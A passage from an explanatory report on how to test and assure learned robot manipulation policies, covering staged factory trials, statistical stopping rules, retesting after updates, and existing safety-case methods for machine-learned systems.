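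A Siemens factory trial shows how reliability can be tested in stages. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, trained π0.5 to put a transparent bag of accessories into a box. They started with a few neatly arranged bags, made the pile more difficult in each round, and required at least 70% success before moving on. They also sorted the failures by type. In 65% of them, part of the contents stayed on top of the product.

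The final success rate fell short of the team's expectations. Judging by the percentages for each type of failure, the robot failed at least 13 times in each of the two hardest runs. If each run took 30 attempts, one for every bag in the bin, the robot succeeded at most 57% of the time in those runs. Passing the earlier stages had not shown that it could handle the full task.

Before a stage starts, the developer also needs to write a *stopping rule* that defines which results will take the robot out of service. Touching a person with more than the permitted force, even once, should be enough. For ordinary failures, the developer can calculate a threshold. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and makes 2,000 attempts a day will fail twice a day on average. If it stops for inspection at the seventh failure in a day, it will stop unnecessarily about once every 220 days. If its failure rate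 rises to 0.5%, the rule has an 87% chance of catching the change on the first day.

Each time developers update a policy, they have to start counting test attempts again. *Physical AI* notes that even a change in control rate or in how many past observations the policy receives alters the system that was tested. This is a serious problem for robots that keep learning at work, as Humanoid intends its robots to do. If one robot made 2,000 attempts a day and received a new policy every night, a day without failures would show only that the policy being replaced had a failure rate below 0.15%. Developers could update less often, or test each version on many robots at once. They might not have to repeat every test of an independent safeguard if the update couldn't change the safeguard or the speeds and loads it was tested with.

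The table lists the evidence that a deployment decision would need. No single source sets out this list.

| Evidence | What it should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of reward errors by severity | How often the reward model approves each degree of harm in the final policy's attempts | Inferred from the false positives that Tian and colleagues found |
| Task trials | The success rate, with an interval, from blind trials over many days | Blind, matched trials from Atreya and colleagues; the number and spread of trials are inferred |
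| Deliberate hazard tests | How often the policy acts dangerously when a known hazard arises | The approach comes from *SafeStage*; the number of tests is inferred |
| Tests of the safeguards alone | That they prevent harm even when the policy behaves as badly as possible | *SURE* calls for physical safeguards; testing them with a deliberately bad program is inferred |
| Staged release with stopping rules | That results hold up as conditions get harder and more people are nearby | Stages from Zhu and colleagues; the stopping rules are inferred |
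| Retesting after each update | That the evidence applies to the version in use | *Physical AI* notes that changed settings alter the tested system; how much to repeat is inferred |

### Has anyone published a safety case?

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine this kind of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. A search found no published safety case for a learned manipulation policy in real use. The search didn't cover every developer's safety documents, and companies may have unpublished cases.

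Methods for writing a safety case exist. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and argument templates for machine-learned components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. That network has one narrow task, whereas a VLA can produce any movement the arm is capable of, so a safety case for a robot would probably have to rely more on the robot's safeguards.

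*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from single components to whole systems. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) applies it to industrial robots, including humanoids. The closest thing to a safety case for robot manipulation is in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana and colleagues, 2024), which covers a robot that handles nuclear material inside a sealed glovebox so that people don't have to. The robotic system is real and being trialled, but the AI in the safety case is hypothetical.
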